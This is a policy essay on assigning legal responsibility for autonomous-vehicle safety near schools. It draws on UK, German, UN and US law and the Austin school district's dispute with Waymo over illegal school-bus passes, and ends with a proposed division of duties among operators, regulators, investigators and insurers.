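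Removing the operator from the car doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Remote agents are the people most likely to be blamed next for failures they have little control over, as suggested by the early headline that attributed the Austin school-bus pass to human error.

### Assigning duties by law

Britain has gone furthest in writing these duties down. Section 2 of its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, quotes a further requirement that these vehicles make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet that had fewer crashes than average but drove carelessly past schools could meet the second requirement but not the first.

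Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives. If nobody aboard has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator keeps the car roadworthy and deals with breakdowns and other incidents, according to UK Parliament's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the law firm Ashfords, explains that the person in the driving seat isn't responsible for how the car drives while it is driving itself.

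Companies must also disclose safety data and can face criminal penalties if they do not, as Shoosmiths notes in *Automated Vehicles Act*. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured. A manager who hid how fast cars passed schools could therefore face prosecution, while an engineer who made an honest mistake in choosing a speed probably would not. This seems roughly right, because criminal penalties for honest mistakes would encourage people to hide them.

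Most of this is not yet in force. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The first working parts, which cover taxi- and bus-style services, have already taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). On 17 June 2026, the government published ten draft safety principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). These are mainly for deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but the full consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, adds that a regulator might also use them later to decide whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction.

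Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously, and therefore couldn't help in the last second before a collision. The law also requires a public authority to approve the area where the vehicle operates, which is more useful for a school street because officials can object beforehand.

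The United Nations body behind Regulation 157 has been working on broader rules for automated driving systems. The text its expert working party approved in January 2026 would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, document a case that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it in service. These duties would help trace responsibility to people, since someone has to prepare the safety case and keep it up to date.

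In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, and states regulate driving. NHTSA can order a recall, but no federal agency approves a robotaxi before it goes into service. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. California requires permits and $5 million of financial cover. Before July 2026, its police could not issue a ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, because there was no driver, but they can now issue a notice to the company.

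William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman propose that courts treat the ADS as a "computer driver" and apply the long-established duty of care that human drivers owe other people. The manufacturer would be liable if a human who drove the same way would be negligent. The injured person would not need to find a defect in the software, which might require expensive experts and access to the company's code. Widen and Koopman would also give a person at least ten seconds after the system hands back control before she could share the blame, which is far more realistic than the half-second warnings in the 2025 tests.

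In the Santa Monica case, a jury would ask whether a reasonable driver would have passed that queue at 17 mph. This test is simple and rightly focuses on how the car approached the queue. Its weakness, which *Changing Lanes* identified, is that the company learns the acceptable speed only after a child has been hurt. A speed rule written in advance would give both the engineers and the jury a standard to work from.

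### Austin asks for eight hours a day

The dispute in Austin was about who may decide such things before anyone is hurt. On 20 November 2025, the school district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). It reported three more illegal passes of school buses in two days and an average of about 1.5 a week. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating for a little over eight hours a day until it could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law. It wanted an answer by the end of 20 November.

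Waymo refused to suspend service. It disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to a district police official cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA did not order a suspension either; Topka only asked about one in a message four days after the letter. Axios reported that Waymo again declined to suspend service when it announced its recall in early December.

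The district repeated its request on 14 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. NTSB records show another incident that day, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo does not appear to have ever suspended service during school hours.

The district could only make requests, because Texas has barred local governments from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. A 2025 law requires companies to obtain authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend it, but that requirement did not take effect until 2026.

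A district police official told the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend once they have a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that about 98% of ticketed drivers don't get a second ticket. The comparison is weaker evidence against Waymo than it seems, because most people rarely meet a stopped school bus, so few would get a second ticket even if they had learned nothing. It also treats the whole fleet as one driver, which is fair in that the cars share the same software, but the fleet covers far more miles than any person.

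On the numbers alone, Waymo's refusal to suspend service during the disputed hours is easier to defend than its critics suggest. Its own benchmark implies that its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose its Austin cars drove 50,000 miles a week (an invented figure) during those hours. Replacing them with average human drivers would add one injury crash every six or seven weeks. In that time, at the November rate, the cars would illegally pass about ten buses. The suspension would therefore prevent more injury crashes than it caused only if more than about one in ten illegal passes hurt somebody. Waymo reported no collisions in any of the actual passes.

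This calculation is probably too favourable to Waymo. A child struck beside a bus may suffer far worse injuries than a typical crash victim, and some passengers would take a city bus instead of driving during the suspension. Even if correcting for both made the suspension ten times as valuable, one pass in 100 would have to hurt a child to justify it.

Waymo would have done better to put trained drivers in its cars during school hours than to carry on as before. It is now doing this on freeways, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. A supervisor can easily keep a stopped car from moving, even if they cannot react within half a second to save a child. The cars would have kept most of their safety advantage, and Waymo could have kept collecting evidence about the repair, which would have been impossible under a complete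 suspension.

Waymo also made the decision alone, had a commercial interest in it, and doesn't appear to have published the risk assessment behind it. The district had the opposite bias because the disadvantages to passengers didn't affect it, so neither Waymo nor the district was in a good position to decide for both.

### An allocation for the school street

The following proposed division of duties would suit a street like 24th Street. Parts of it go beyond current law in California and Texas.

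| Decision | Who makes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed beside the school | State regulator sets the assumptions, a named person at the operator approves the resulting speed | Outside reviewer, from fleet records |
| Service at drop-off time | Operator at first, state regulator after a documented objection | School district, using bus and street cameras |
| Halting service | Operator or state regulator, or emergency officials for a small area | State regulator decides when service resumes |
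| Investigation | NTSB for causes, NHTSA for defects | Both publish their findings |
| Compensation | Operator's insurer pays first | Courts settle disputes |

The regulator should set the speed at which a hidden child is assumed to run out, because this assumption determines how much risk other people's children bear. With the 2.5 m/s suggested earlier and 1.5 metres of clearance, the car's limit would be about 11 mph. The school should supply the hours when the limit applies, since it knows when pupils arrive. The limit should also extend well past the last school sign, so that the car doesn't speed up 40 feet later among the same children. A company whose car kept to the limit and still hit a child should not automatically be at fault, but one whose car exceeded it should have to prove that the extra speed made no difference.

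Whether to operate at drop-off time is a separate decision from the speed limit, because a slow car can still fail to stop for a school bus. The operator can reasonably make this decision until a violation near pupils is documented. It should then have one day to either suspend driverless service at those hours or put trained drivers in the cars. The state regulator would then have two weeks to decide what happens next. This rule would prevent Waymo from running the cars without drivers during the dispute, without letting the district keep them away indefinitely. It would probably have prevented the pass on 12 January, 53 days after the district's letter.

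More than one party needs the power to halt service, because a threat may affect a single street or the whole fleet. California officials can already send electronic messages that keep cars out of an area. Operators can act fastest across a fleet. In May 2026, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving nearly three weeks before its Safety Board decided on a recall, according to a filing published by NHTSA (2026).

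But the operator should not be the only one to decide when it is safe to start again. California banned Waymo from freeways six days after three of its cars entered a closure near Burlingame. CBS News reports that Waymo had already made corrections for similar events in May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows the department that its new corrections work. Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in every other market that had them, including Austin, although California's order didn't apply there, so it can evidently withdraw part of its service at short notice when it chooses to.

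Investigators need to be independent and quick. The NTSB can't punish anyone or order a recall, which may make companies more candid, and it has made the Austin school district a party to its school-bus investigation alongside Waymo. But Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, during which the software may change many times. NHTSA therefore needs the driving records within days. After the Santa Monica collision, it requested 30 seconds of video, which covers about 230 metres at 17 mph. That should include the approach to the queue but perhaps not the drop-off outside the school, where the car had its best chance to detect the other children, so five minutes would be better.

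Compensation should not wait until investigators decide who was at fault. In Britain, the insurer of a car that was driving itself must pay the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule in California would let an injured child's family receive payment within weeks, even if the child had crossed in the wrong place. The family would not have to prove anything about software. If investigators later traced the crash to a supplier's faulty sensor or a wrong speed on a public map, the insurer could seek the money from the supplier or the city.
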